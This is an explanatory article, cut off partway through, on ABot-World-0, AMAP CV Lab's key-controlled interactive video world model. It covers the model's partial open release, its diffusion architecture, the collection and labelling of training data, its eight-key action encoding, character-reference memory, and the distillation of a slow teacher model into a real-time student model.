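# ABot-World-0, an interactive world model that runs on one graphics card

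## What AMAP released in July 2026 and how interactive world models work

ABot-World-0 is an interactive world model, a neural network that generates open-ended video in response to a user's key presses. AMAP CV Lab, the computer vision laboratory of Alibaba's mapping business, released it in July 2026. The user supplies a starting picture and a short description of the scene. The W, A, S and D keys then move a character or the camera forward, left, back and right, while I, J, K and L turn the camera. The model generates streets and hillsides beyond the starting picture as the user reaches them. According to the lab's technical report, *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (ABot-World Team, 2026), the model produces 1280×704-pixel video at up to 16 frames per second on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, using about 19 GiB of memory. The report gives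 a delay of 1.2 seconds between a key press and the first frame that responds.

The same eight keys control both a first-person view and a third-person view with a visible character. The user can add reference pictures of the character. *ABot-World-0-5B-LF*, YiYiXu's adaptation of the model to a widely used software library, uses five, one of the head and four of the figure from the left, right, front and back. The program receives the key presses as a list of eight zeros and ones. A 1 in first place means that the user is holding W, and a 1 in last place means that the user is holding L. If the user holds both, the character walks and the view turns.

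### The lab and its releases

Amap, known in China as Gaode, is Alibaba's mapping and navigation platform. AMAP CV Lab works on maps, autonomous driving, digital humans, robots, world models, 3D reconstruction and general deep learning. Amap uses the ABot name for a robot-control framework as well as for video, as Cao (2026) reported in *Alibaba unit says 5-in-1 AI gives robots unified brain, body*.

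The video model came out in stages. On 9 July the lab published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), the code to run it, an interface for local use and an online playground, according to the page that accompanies the download, AMAP CV Lab's *ABot-World* (2026). WorldRoam-Bench, a new test for interactive world models that Amap built with Tsinghua, Peking and Nanjing universities, was announced the same day, according to 凤凰网科技's *高德发布WorldRoam-Bench，聚焦交互式世界模型长时漫游评测* (2026). The playground was already called ABot-World Studio, but Gasgoo's *Amap Launches ABot-World Studio, a General World Model Development Platform* (2026) dates the Studio's official launch to 14 July. The technical report followed on 21 July, according to its Hugging Face page, *ABot-World-0* (2026).

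The lab licenses the project under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. The licence covers only what the lab has published, and some of the work behind the model remains private.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Student: the fast model that people play, with 5 billion parameters | Public since 9 July |
| Supporting networks: text encoder, video compressor and a lighter version of the compressor | Public, in the same download |
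| Code and local interface for running the model | Public since 9 July |
| Technical report | Public since 21 July |
| Teacher: the slower model from which the lab trained the student | On the lab's roadmap, without a date |
| Training code | Neither published nor on the roadmap |
| Training data | Neither published nor on the roadmap; part of it comes from Amap's own non-public street scans and aerial photographs |

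A developer can therefore run the student, modify it or build a product on it, but cannot repeat the training that produced it. Gasgoo called the ABot-World series "fully open source", but Amap (2026) accurately wrote in its press release of 16 July that it had "partially open-sourced" the weights, code and deployment guides. When the company announced an updated model on 3 August, in *ABot-World-0 Sustains 24 Hours of Interactive Inference on a Single Consumer GPU* (2026), it did not mention releasing the teacher, the training code or the data.

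### How a diffusion model makes video

ABot-World-0 is a diffusion model. In training, such a model receives real video with random noise added, ranging from a little to so much that nothing of the picture remains, and learns to estimate the clean video. To generate new video, the program starts from pure noise and applies the model several times. Each pass, called a denoising step, brings the result closer to a clean picture. The resulting scene depends on the patterns the model learned in training and on the conditions that steer it, which here are the text, pictures and key presses.

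Every denoising step is a full run of the network, so the number of steps largely determines the speed. Conventional diffusion models take dozens of steps, but *Orbia* (2026), a study of whether generated videos form a consistent 3D world, ran the released student with four.

Even four denoising steps would be too slow on raw pixels. One frame of 1280×704 pixels, with three colour values each, contains about 2.7 million numbers, and each second of video has sixteen frames. A separate network, called a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses video into a much smaller set of numbers and can decode them back into pictures with a small loss of detail. In ABot-World-0, the VAE packs four successive video frames into one latent frame. All the denoising happens on latent frames, which the VAE's decoder then turns into video.

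The main network, a diffusion transformer (DiT), does the denoising. It cuts each latent frame into small patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a list of numbers. An operation called attention then updates every token with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. Attention works across space and time, so a patch of road can take its texture from the road beside it and its position from earlier frames.

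The lab built this network by further training Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an openly available model that generates video clips from text or a picture. Wan2.2 could already generate a wide range of objects and movement, but it could not respond to keyboard input. The lab trained it to match the motion in the video to the keys pressed.

### Why live play needs a different kind of model

Most video generators produce a whole clip at once, and attention runs in both directions: the tokens of an early frame draw on later frames as well as earlier ones. This helps quality, because the network can settle the beginning and the end of a movement together. The lab's teacher works this way. The ABot-World Team writes its task as a probability:

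$$p(v_{1:T} \mid v_0,\ a_{1:T},\ c)$$

Here $v_0$ is the starting frame, $v_{1:T}$ are the $T$ frames to generate, $a_{1:T}$ are the keys held during each frame, and $c$ is the text and reference pictures. The vertical bar means "given".

Nobody can play the teacher live because its formula requires $a_{1:T}$, the complete list of key presses, before generation starts, when the player has not yet chosen them all. The program also couldn't show the first frame early, because every frame depends on all the others until the last denoising step.

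The student has a narrower task:

$$p(v_{t:t+L-1} \mid v_{0:t-1},\ a_{t:t+L-1},\ c)$$

The student generates only the next $L$ frames, using the frames that already exist and only the keys for those $L$ frames. Engineers call such a model causal because information flows only from past to future, so the student cannot go back and adjust a frame to suit what comes later.

The $L$ frames form a chunk. In ABot-World-0, a chunk is three latent frames, which decode to 12 video frames, or three quarters of a second at 16 frames per second. A model that generated one frame at a time could respond to a key press in the next frame, but it would need a full round of denoising for each frame. Generating a chunk takes one round for all 12 frames and keeps motion smoother within them, but a key pressed while a chunk is under way has no effect until the next one.

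Each new chunk must fit what came before, so its tokens attend to those of earlier chunks. For every token, the attention layers compute two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. The key determines how strongly other tokens draw on this one, and the value is what they take from it. Once a chunk is finished, its keys and values no longer change, so the program stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new chunk.

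If the cache kept everything, it would eventually fill the graphics card's memory. The model therefore keeps only recent entries and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. The cache is no larger after a day of play than after a few minutes, which allows a run with no built-in limit. However, a street the user left long ago is no longer in the cache and doesn't directly shape the picture. If the user turns back, the model has to generate the street again from the recent frames, the text and the reference pictures, and it may look different.

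### Why long runs decay

In a rollout, the model's own output becomes the input for the next chunk. Rollouts typically suffer from drift, a buildup of errors over time. In the basic form of training, a causal model continues real video, whose earlier frames are free of such errors. During play, it continues frames it generated itself, which contain small errors, such as a face that is slightly off or a colour that is slightly too strong. The model can't tell an error from a feature of the scene, so it carries the error forward and adds new ones.

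At 16 frames per second, a minute of play takes 80 chunks and an hour takes 4,800. If each chunk were one per cent more saturated than the last, the colours would be more than twice as strong after a minute. Real errors are less regular, but they also compound, and the model's predictions get worse as the frames become less like its training video. The ABot-World Team lists the usual symptoms in models of this type: picture quality falls, characters change identity, movement slows, and the video may eventually freeze.

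Amap says most interactive world models stay stable for only 30 seconds to a minute. In July it reported ABot-World-0 runs of more than an hour, and in August it reported runs of 24 hours. It credits LongForcing, the last stage of the student model's training, which corrects the model on long rollouts it generated itself.

### How a game engine differs

A video game can look much the same on screen, but its engine stores the shape and position of every wall, the state of every door and the rules for how things move. When the player presses a key, the engine updates this data and draws the view from the camera's new position. A house behind the player remains in the data, so it is still there, unchanged, when the player turns round.

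ABot-World-0 keeps no such records. It retains the scene only in its recent frames, and its rules are regularities it learned from video. In one of the lab's examples, a wall blocks a walker, although the lab never gave the model physical rules or labelled collisions. Control is also less precise, because a programmer can tell an engine to move the camera exactly two metres and turn it 30 degrees, while ABot-World-0 takes only held keys. *Orbia* reports that the interfaces of ABot-World-0 and its rivals Genie 3 and HappyOyster offer no way to set the distance or angle for a given frame.

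ABot-World-0 generates a scene from a picture and a sentence, so users don't need the artists and programmers that a game studio needs to build each new setting.

Some developers combine the two methods. 机器之心's *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026) describes a system from Ant Group, Westlake University and Zhejiang University in which ordinary code tracks the objects, the rules of motion and the camera. The code produces a crude sketch of the scene, such as a blocky racing car, and a video model turns it into a realistic picture. In one of the team's demonstrations, a tester steered the car with a gamepad stick, and another showed 30 minutes of racing without a cut or reset. The article argues that a model which goes straight from key to picture must act as both physics engine and renderer, which makes it harder to control precisely and to change the rules. However, the combined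 method requires someone to first write the program that runs the world.

### ABot-World Studio and the separate 3D model

Amap's Studio lets a user enter text or a picture and explore the result as interactive video, generated by ABot-World-0, or as a stored 3D scene, made by a different model called ABot-3DWorld 0. The lab published its report on the second model, *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026), on 13 July.

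ABot-3DWorld 0 stores its scenes by 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a place as a great many small, soft-edged, coloured blobs at fixed positions in space. A computer can draw them from any viewpoint. The model builds a scene in four stages, which *ABot-3DWorld 0* sets out:

1. It turns the user's text, pictures or video into a 360-degree panorama and a cloud of points that marks where surfaces lie.
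2. A planner reads from the points where a camera could travel and chooses a path that covers the space.
3. A video generator with 14 billion parameters produces panoramic video along that path.
4. A reconstruction program converts the video into blobs and repairs places where the views disagree.

The two models have complementary weaknesses. In *高德发布通用世界模型工坊ABot-World Studio，5090单卡可小时级生成交互式3D世界*, 钟 (2026) points out that interactive video responds to the user from moment to moment but ends with the session. Users can save a 3D scene, share it and come back to it, but separate scenes are not connected. To link them, Amap added what it calls a "spatial teleport". The user places an anchor point in each of two scenes, and when the user crosses from one to the other, the Studio unloads the first and loads the second. According to Gasgoo, users can export their results as video or 3D files.

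ABot-World-0 takes recent frames, key presses, text and reference pictures as input. It has no stored map of its own, although it shares a product with a 3D model. The ABot-World Team names persistent scene memory as a possible future extension.

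## Collecting and labelling the training video

To train ABot-World-0 to respond to a keyboard, AMAP CV Lab needed video with a record of the keys a player held at every frame. Most video has no such record. In a tourist's film of a walk through Rome, the view moves forward and turns left, but no key press caused either movement. In *EgoCS-400K*, which presents a dataset of first-person gameplay, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that web video covers many kinds of scene but has no record of the actions behind them. Robot recordings include the actions, but they are expensive and show fewer kinds of scene.

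The lab combined three sources with different strengths.

| Source | Where the key labels come from | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-budget games | Software reads the controls from the running game | Exact labels, detailed settings, visible characters | Only the places and visual styles of the chosen games |
| Simulations | A program computes them from a known camera path | Exact geometry and full control of the scene | Someone has to design or record the paths |
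| Internet video | A program estimates the camera path, then computes them | Real light, natural camera movement, the widest variety | Errors in the labels |

### Games, simulations and internet video

Games are the largest source. The ABot-World Team used several, with open-world exploration, city driving and horse riding, in both first and third person. Third-person footage shows how a character's body moves, which a first-person view mostly hides. For each frame, the software stored a 1920×1080 picture, the camera's position and direction, and the player's controls. Since every game has its own controls, the team translated them into the model's eight keys.

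Some of the simulations are artificial scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine. The rest use street scans and aerial photographs from Amap's own mapping business. The lab's reconstruction software, ABot-3DGS, turns these into scenes made of 3D Gaussian splats, and a virtual camera films them. According to *ABot-3DWorld 0*, some of the lab's source footage comes from phones and consumer panoramic cameras, and one reconstruction can cover more than 100,000 square metres.

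Only the camera moves in these reconstructed scenes. *ABot-Earth 0.5* (2026), the lab's report on a model that builds 3D cities from satellite pictures, explains that the software automatically removes vehicles and pedestrians. ABot-World-0 can learn from the reconstructions how a real street looks from different positions, but it has to learn about traffic and pedestrians from other video.

The virtual camera follows either a computed geometric path or one that a person recorded with a physical device. The recorded paths include natural hand shake and people's tendency to look at something twice. A program checks each path for collisions before rendering the video.

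Other developers also combine engine scenes, game recordings and real footage. *Building Pretraining Data for World Models* (2026), a report on producing video with Unreal Engine, describes two models that do this. One, presented in *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026), uses the same eight keys as ABot-World-0, and the engine supplies the exact key label and camera position for every frame. Amap's private street scans and aerial photographs are harder for a competitor to match.

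### Turning camera movement into key presses

The internet footage includes driving videos, walking tours and aerial shots. The lab cuts it into clips at scene changes. Pose estimation software then calculates the camera's position and direction in each frame, mainly from how objects shift across the picture. The lab chooses the estimation method based on whether the scene is indoors, how much of it moves and how much surface texture it has.

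The next program compares neighbouring frames. Let $\Delta p$ be the camera's change of position, $f$ the direction in which it points and $r$ the direction to its right, with $f$ and $r$ of length one. The program projects the movement onto the camera's own axes:

$$m_{\text{forward}} = \Delta p \cdot f, \qquad m_{\text{right}} = \Delta p \cdot r$$

A frame gets the label W if the camera moved forward by more than a threshold, and S if it moved backward by more than the threshold. Sideways movement gives A or D in the same way, and changes in the camera's direction give the turning keys. This method is common. *Yume-1.5* (2025) applies a version of it to walking videos, and *RELIC* (2025) applies one to Unreal Engine recordings that contain camera paths but no key presses.

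As an example with invented numbers, suppose a video has 30 frames per second and the threshold is 1 cm per frame. A walker whose camera faces east moves 4 cm east between two frames, a normal walking pace. All of the movement is forward, so the label is W. If the camera had faced north, the same movement would have been to the right, and the label would have been D.

Suppose the software estimates the camera's position correctly but estimates its direction as 20 degrees too far to the right. Relative to that wrong direction, the walker moved $4\cos 20° \approx 3.8$ cm forward and $4\sin 20° \approx 1.4$ cm to the left. Both numbers exceed the threshold, so the program records W and A together. The video shows someone walking straight ahead, so the model learns that pressing W and A together moves the walker straight ahead. A threshold of 2 cm would remove the false A, but it would also erase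 real movements too slow to reach it.

A path that software recovers from ordinary video also has no reliable unit of length, because a small room filmed from close up can look the same as a large one filmed from further away. Another Alibaba team working on interactive world models met this problem when measuring how well generated video followed commands (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *World-in-Context*). The team counted a movement only if it exceeded 0.4 per cent of the scene's typical depth per second. The ABot-World-0 lab does not say what movement threshold it used or how it handled scale.

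Chen and colleagues also filter out the bobbing of a walker's head before they assign keys, because the program could otherwise label it as deliberate movement. They found third-person footage hard to label cleanly, because a camera that follows a character loosely does not move exactly as the character does.

Even with a perfect camera path, the labels would leave out speed and any key press that has no visible effect. The threshold turns both a stroll and a fast drive into W, so the model has to infer the right pace from the picture. When a player holds W against a wall and stands still, a program that looks only at camera movement records nothing, even though a game would record the W. The lab computes its simulation labels from movement too, so only the game recordings can give the model direct examples of what happens when someone tries to walk through a wall.

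### How WorldExplorer gathers recordings

WorldExplorer is the lab's software for exploring games and simulated scenes and recording the results. The ABot-World Team built it because human players behave naturally but are slow and costly to record, while scripts can run continuously but do only what their programmers planned. Conventional AI agents can explore more freely, but they may keep to a few routes or earn their training reward without exploring usefully.

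Recording human players can still be practical. *From Pixels to States* (2026), a study of world models as game engines, collected over 90 hours of boss fights in *Black Myth: Wukong* from crowdsourced players of varied skill, who needed no extra hardware.

WorldExplorer first chooses a destination, preferring regions it has never visited and then searching nearby areas. If neither gives it a goal, it moves forward while checking for collisions. It needs a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces on which a character can move. The lab reports high coverage with few repeat visits, which makes recording efficient but may also leave the model with few examples of returning to a place and finding it unchanged. *WorldCam* (2026), which presents a model for 3D game worlds, told its players to revisit locations. The lab's hand-recorded camera paths may fill some of this gap.

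As WorldExplorer moves, programs running in parallel record the picture and the camera's position, direction and lens settings, along with the controls and the state of the environment. Each item carries a timestamp in milliseconds. The lab puts the timing error between them at under 33 milliseconds, less than one frame at 30 frames per second. If key presses were timestamped several frames late, the view in the training data would turn before the key press that caused it.

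Other projects align their data differently. The Unreal Engine pipeline in *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) records the picture, camera and key presses in the same engine update, across more than 1,000 scenes. *ReWorld* (2026) checked existing walking videos by comparing how fast the picture moved with how fast the camera turned in its recorded path, and found a median lag of zero.

Task templates determine what WorldExplorer does in a scene. They cover ordinary navigation, free exploration, close looks at landmarks and situations that are rare in normal play. The lab can also vary the location, weather, time of day, traffic, viewpoint and type of vehicle.

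Results from training then change the mixture. Suppose the model handles a daytime drive well but fails when a rider turns in heavy rain. The process has four steps:

1. A monitoring program tracks the model's performance in each category.
2. A second program scores combinations of scene and action and picks out the weak ones, here turning on horseback in rain.
3. A third raises their share of future recordings, but keeps a minimum for every category so that the model doesn't lose skills it already has.
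4. WorldExplorer selects the matching templates and scene settings and records more of that material.

The loop runs automatically, but it can only improve what the lab measures. A weakness that spans several of the lab's categories may not show up in the scores. WorldExplorer cannot produce more internet video, so the loop directs new recording only in games and simulations.

The idea is plausible, but the lab has not published a test of it. Its experiments compare the finished model with rivals, and LongForcing with another training method, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the feedback loop. A direct test would train two models on equal amounts of video, one with fixed shares and one with shares that the loop adjusts. Without that test, people outside the lab can't tell how much of the model's performance comes from the loop rather than from the large amount of exact game data.

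### What the filters reject and what they only flag

Raw game recordings contain menus, death scenes and glitches, which the model could reproduce in its output. The lab filters the recordings with 14 automatic checks and a vision-language model, a network that can describe and assess pictures in words. The filtering has three stages, starting with quick file checks that remove broken clips before the slower analysis.

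The first stage rejects clips with missing files, inconsistent frame counts, wrong resolutions or dropped frames, because such clips are useless for learning the link between keys and motion.

The second stage examines the content. The vision-language model looks for menus, loading screens, pop-ups and rendering faults. Other checks detect when a camera passes through an object, or when there is a sudden vertical jump, which can mean that a character has sunk through the ground. The software cuts out deaths, cutscenes and footage from the edge of the map, and checks that the key labels line up with the video. If the character in a third-person clip is hard to see, the software keeps the clip but flags it, so that training can give it a different weight.

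The third stage scores each remaining clip on how well its key presses match the camera's movement and flags clips where the screen's colours shift, but it removes none. The lab uses the scores and flags to decide how much weight a clip gets and when it enters training. Keeping mismatched clips is sensible for games, because a mismatch may be a recording error or may be a player walking into a wall. The score is less useful for internet video, where the key presses are derived from the estimated camera path, so the two can agree perfectly even when the path is wrong.

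### Captions, tags and character pictures

A vision-language model also writes a caption for each clip. The caption describes the setting, weather, light and notable events, but leaves out how the camera moves. If the captions for left turns said "the camera turns left", the world model could learn to turn in response to the text and respond less to the keys. During play, the scene description can stay the same while the player turns in any direction.

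Developers disagree about how much else a caption should contain. Chen and colleagues describe only the unchanging scene and leave all movement to the controls. *Yume-1.5* uses captions about events for part of its training, so that users can trigger events with text. The lab's captions fall between the two. The lab also starts each game clip's caption with a marker for that game, which helps the model keep the games' visual styles separate.

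Separate tags record whether a scene is indoors or outdoors, urban or rural, along with the weather, time of day, vehicle and viewpoint. The lab can use these tags to balance the training mixture, for example so that it doesn't have too many sunny streets and too few snowy nights.

Third-person clips also supply reference pictures of the character. The software finds frames in which nothing blocks the character and uses the angle between camera and character to crop views from the front, back, left and right. An image model then completes the face to make a standard frontal portrait. These pictures let the lab train the world model to keep a character's appearance consistent.

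### What the lab has not disclosed

*Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* does not give the size of the training data in hours or clips, the exact share of each source or the titles of the games. It also omits the names of the pose estimators, the full list of the 14 checks and the number of clips those checks rejected. A developer could build a similar pipeline from the description, but could not recreate the training set or work out how much data the result requires.

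Some other teams disclose more about their game footage. *ReWorld* takes its footage from 494.7 hours of recordings across 168 games. The *WorldCam* team names its three games, *Counter-Strike*, *Xonotic* and *Unvanquished*, and takes its published game pictures only from the last two, which have open licences. Without knowing which games were used to train ABot-World-0, outsiders cannot check the licences or confirm the lab's claim that the scenes and characters in some of its demonstrations are unlike those in the training data.

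Chen and colleagues trained versions of their model on about 50,000, 100,000 and 125,000 clips to test the effect of more data. The ABot-World-0 lab has not reported such an experiment. About a quarter of the 100,000 navigation clips Chen and colleagues used came from a dataset called ABot-World-Explorer, which they list as open source. This suggests that some of the lab's recordings have reached at least one other team within Alibaba. However, they cite only the ABot-World-0 technical report as the dataset's source, and that report does not mention a public release.

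## Making the model obey eight keys and keep a character's appearance

AMAP CV Lab built ABot-World-0 from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a video generator that Alibaba's Wan team released on 28 July 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B generates 720p video at 24 frames per second. Wan (2025) reports that a five-second clip takes just under nine minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Wan2.2 takes no key presses, so its users have little control over the movement. From a photograph of a country road, it might generate a walk along the road, a slow turn towards the fields or a still view with moving grass, any of which would suit the photograph. A user can ask for one of them in the text, but the text applies to the whole clip, so the user can't use it to start a turn at a particular frame.

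### Training the teacher

Wan2.2 models the probability of a clip given a starting frame and a text, $p(v_{1:T} \mid v_0, c)$. To make the teacher, the lab trained it further to also take the keys for every frame, $a_{1:T}$, and reference pictures as part of $c$. This was full-parameter fine-tuning, meaning the lab updated all the network's weights. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation of these models, describes a way to add controls that takes less compute, in which developers leave the original network unchanged and train only an attached module. That preserves what the network has already learned. Full fine-tuning can erase some of it, but it lets every layer learn how movement follows from a key, such as how a horse shifts its legs when the rider turns.

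*Wan* also sets out the task on which its team trained the network. The program takes a clean clip $z$ in latent form, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and asks the network $u$ for the direction that leads from the noise to the clip:

$$z_\lambda = \lambda z + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert u(z_\lambda, \lambda, \text{conditions}) - (z - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

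The ABot-World Team does not report the teacher's loss, but developers who fine-tune such a model normally keep the original loss and add the new inputs to the conditions. This is enough to teach the model what the keys do. When the mixture is nearly all noise, the clip gives little sign of which way the camera moves. But in the training clips, the scenery nearly always slides to the left while the player holds L, the key for turning right. A network that uses the key therefore makes smaller errors than one that ignores it, so training adjusts the weights to use the key.

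### Turning key presses into numbers

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), the lab's paper on its own benchmark, defines the turning keys so that I and K tilt the view up and down, and J and L turn it left and right. A turning key rotates the camera on the spot in first person and swings it round the character in third person. The key signal doesn't include the viewpoint, so the network has to infer it from its other inputs.

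The eight zeros and ones for each video frame follow the order W, A, S, D, I, J, K, L. Each pair of opposite keys has three sensible states (one key pressed, the other pressed, or neither), so the four pairs give $3^4 = 81$ sensible commands, including pressing no key at all.

To match the latent frames, the program joins the keys of four successive video frames into one list of 32 numbers. Suppose a player is walking forward and starts to turn right at the third frame:

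| Video frame | Keys held | Eight numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | W | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | W and L | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 4 | W and L | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

The list for this latent frame is the four rows written one after another, which keeps their order. Averaging the rows would take less space, but L would then appear as 0.5 whether the player pressed it early or late. A chunk has three latent frames, so it has three of these lists, or 96 numbers in total.

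In live use, the signal is coarser than this format allows. YiYiXu's *ABot-World-0-5B-LF-Diffusers* supplies one set of eight numbers per chunk, so all 12 frames in a chunk have the same keys. Its example is eight chunks of walking followed by eight of walking while turning right.

### Adding the keys to the picture

The picture reaches the network as tokens, and their number follows from two steps of compression. Wan2.2's VAE reduces width and height by a factor of 16 each, which turns 1280×704 pixels into a grid of 80×44 positions. The diffusion transformer then groups these positions into patches of 2×2 and makes one token from each patch:

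$$\frac{1280}{32} \times \frac{704}{32} = 40 \times 22 = 880 \text{ tokens per latent frame}$$

A chunk has 2,640 tokens. The picture is 704 pixels high instead of the usual 720 because its height must be a multiple of 32. With the VAE in *Wan*, which reduces width and height only by a factor of 8, each latent frame would need 3,520 tokens instead of 880. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so four times as many tokens would mean sixteen times as many comparisons.

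A small network called the Action Control Adapter converts each list of 32 numbers into 880 additions, one for every token. The lab took its design from adapters for camera control, which expect a value at each pixel. A key press has no position in the picture, so the program presumably copies the 32 numbers to every pixel first, although the ABot-World Team does not describe this step. The adapter then works as follows:

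1. An operation called PixelUnshuffle gathers each block of 16×16 pixels into one position. It discards nothing, so each of the 80×44 positions now holds 32 × 256 = 8,192 numbers.
2. A convolution, a layer that applies the same small set of weights across the whole grid, merges each group of 2×2 positions. This leaves 40×22 positions, the same as the picture tokens.
3. Further convolution layers refine the result.

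The program adds the outcome to the picture tokens before they enter the transformer:

$$\hat{z} = \text{PatchEmbed}(z) + \mathcal{F}_\psi(\tilde{a})$$

Here $\text{PatchEmbed}(z)$ denotes the picture tokens, $\tilde{a}$ the packed keys and $\mathcal{F}_\psi$ the adapter. If every pixel starts with the same 32 numbers, nearly the same signal reaches every token. But when the player walks forward, a house on the left has to slide left and one on the right has to slide right. The adapter cannot supply this difference, so the transformer's layers have to derive it from each token's position in the picture, which is a good reason to retrain the whole network.

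Other developers feed in controls at more than one point. The camera module in *Wan* takes six numbers for each pixel, which describe the line of sight from the camera through that pixel, and uses them to rescale and shift the network's intermediate results in every block of layers. *VD3D* (2024), a study of camera control in video transformers, found that simply adding such line-of-sight features to the patches gave almost no control. The ABot-World Team argues that addition is enough for keys because they are discrete, line up with the frames and state directly what the user wants. It expects that camera paths, learned actions and instructions in words may need a more elaborate method.

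The argument is plausible, since 81 commands are far easier to tell apart than an endless range of camera positions. The finished model's command-following scores also show that addition can work. But the lab has not compared the adapter with any other method on the same data, so it is unclear whether control at every layer would be more accurate.

### Why the lab chose keys

Many interactive models instead take a camera path, which gives a position and a direction for each frame and can specify a view exactly. The lab objects that these paths usually measure position from a fixed origin, often the first frame, so a long session can produce coordinates far larger than any in the model's training data. A player walking straight ahead at 1.4 metres per second would be five kilometres from the origin after an hour, while a one-minute training clip would cover about 84 metres. Developers can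 reset the origin from time to time, but the scene may become inconsistent at each reset. Key presses avoid this problem because the signal for W is the same after an hour as in the first second.

This objection does not apply to every kind of camera control. *EchoWM* (2026), which presents a world model for first and third person, converts both keys and camera positions into a path of relative movements, which do not grow with the length of the walk. Differences of scale are harder to avoid. *WorldPlay* (2025) reports that training on camera positions alone is less stable because a unit of distance varies between videos, whereas keys let a model learn believable movement in both very small and very large scenes.

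*WorldPlay* nevertheless uses both signals, because the program can't determine from keys alone where the camera has been. Pressing W for four seconds and then S for four seconds returns the player to the start only if the model moves the player equally far in both directions. A program with exact positions can look up earlier frames from the same spot and give them to the model again. The lab gave up this easy way to add a memory for places when it relied on keys alone.

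A third method needs no labels. The model learns from ordinary video its own set of codes for the changes between frames, called latent actions. Google DeepMind's first Genie model learned to generate playable scenes in this way. Connecting the codes to real controls is difficult. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that codes learned from natural video describe changes relative to the camera, so the same real command can correspond to different codes depending on where the camera is. The researchers had to train an extra module that uses past frames to translate commands into codes. *Olaf-World* (2026), a study of how to make such codes consistent between scenes, acknowledges that recorded keys give strong control but notes that they tie a model to one set of actions.

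The lab's choice makes sense for ABot-World-0 because its largest source of video is games, which record the controls exactly, and its users have keyboards. Latent actions would have discarded the recorded controls and then required a translator to recover them.

### What the keys cannot express

A key is either up or down, so the amount of movement depends on what the model learned. *WorldMark* (2026), another benchmark for interactive world models, found that the size of a single step differs by orders of magnitude between models. Xu and colleagues met the same problem, so they judge each model against an ideal path scaled to that model's own movements.

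Some other control schemes specify movement more precisely, which leaves less for the model to work out. One of the keyboard-and-mouse models that *Action Forcing* (2026) used for comparison has the same on-or-off movement keys, but its mouse input can call for a small or large turn. *ActionRoPE* (2026) covers games where the camera moves in a plane and each command shifts it by a known amount, so the program can write the movement directly into the model's coordinates and the model does not have to learn it. In ABot-World-0, a player can control the size of a turn only by how long they hold L, and when the program sets the keys once per chunk, the shortest possible turn lasts three quarters of a second.

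The eight keys also include no command to grasp, jump, open a door or speak, and none to trigger events such as a sudden storm. A character can still move some objects by walking into them, as a person does with a cardboard box in one of the lab's examples. The ABot-World Team leaves richer actions and events for future work and expects them to need a more structured signal.

### Keeping a character's appearance

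The keys control how a character moves but not how it looks, so drift can change the face, hair and clothes during a long third-person run. To counter this, the lab uses reference-character memory, a set of pictures of the character that stays available throughout the run.

The VAE that encodes the video also encodes these pictures, which the program then turns into tokens and places in front of the video tokens. The transformer can then attend to them as it does to earlier frames. The Wan team had used a similar method to keep a person's face constant in short clips. *Wan* explains that the team supplied the actual pictures instead of a summary from a face-recognition program because such a summary can leave out scars or stickers and is less reliable when the picture is blurred or part of the face is covered.

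Placing pictures in front of a video creates a risk that the network will treat them as its opening frames. The lab prevents this through the tokens' time positions. Before attention compares two tokens, the program rotates their lists of numbers by an angle that depends on each token's position, a technique called rotary position embedding (RoPE). For a token at time $m$ that looks up one at time $n$, the strength of the match is

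$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

where $q$ describes what the first token is looking for, $k$ is the key of the second and $R$ is the rotation. Only the difference $n - m$ matters. Video frames have positions from zero upwards, and the reference pictures have fixed negative positions. With five pictures, for example, these could be −5 to −1. No video frame ever has a negative position, so the network can learn that tokens there show the character and are not a moment in the story.

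Through attention, video tokens can take information from the picture tokens, but not the reverse. Suppose a red jacket has turned slightly orange after 500 chunks. If the picture tokens could draw on the video, they would start to absorb the orange too. Because they can't, the original red is still available for chunk 501. This counteracts the drift but doesn't guarantee the right color, since the new chunk also draws on recent frames with the orange jacket. The lab has not published a test of the model with and without the pictures, so the size of their effect is unknown.

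The fixed reference pictures may also work against changes that should last. If a character falls into mud, the recent frames show a dirty coat while the reference pictures still show a clean one.

Reference-character memory stores only the character's appearance, not places. Xu and colleagues measure memory of places and memory of characters separately in third-person video. For places, they reconstruct the scene in 3D before and after the character returns and compare the shapes. For the character, they cut the figure out of a series of frames and have a vision-language model judge whether it is still the same.

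## Training the model to generate live and for long periods

The lab's teacher model follows the eight keys but cannot run live. The lab makes the student model by copying the teacher and retraining the copy in three stages.

| Stage | Past frames during training | Target | Loss | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Real video | The real next chunk | Squared error | Slow, and untrained on its own errors |
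| ODE distillation | Real video | The chunk that the stage-one model reaches after many steps | Squared error | Still untrained on its own errors |
| LongForcing | The student's own output | Long clips that are probable according to the teacher | Difference between two probability distributions | No record of places that have left the cache |

Most of this training method comes from earlier work. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (2025) turned a generator with two-way attention into a causal one, cut its denoising from 50 steps to four, and used a two-way model to correct the causal one. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues revised the middle stage in *Causal Forcing* (2026), and AMAP CV Lab credits their project on its download page. The lab made its own change in the last stage.

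### Teacher forcing: continuing real video

In the first stage, the program takes a real clip from the training data and mixes noise into one chunk. The network receives the noisy chunk together with the clean frames before it, the keys for the chunk, the text and the reference pictures. It then estimates the direction from the noise to the real chunk. The ABot-World Team prints no loss for this stage, but its description fits the diffusion loss from the teacher's training, applied to one chunk:

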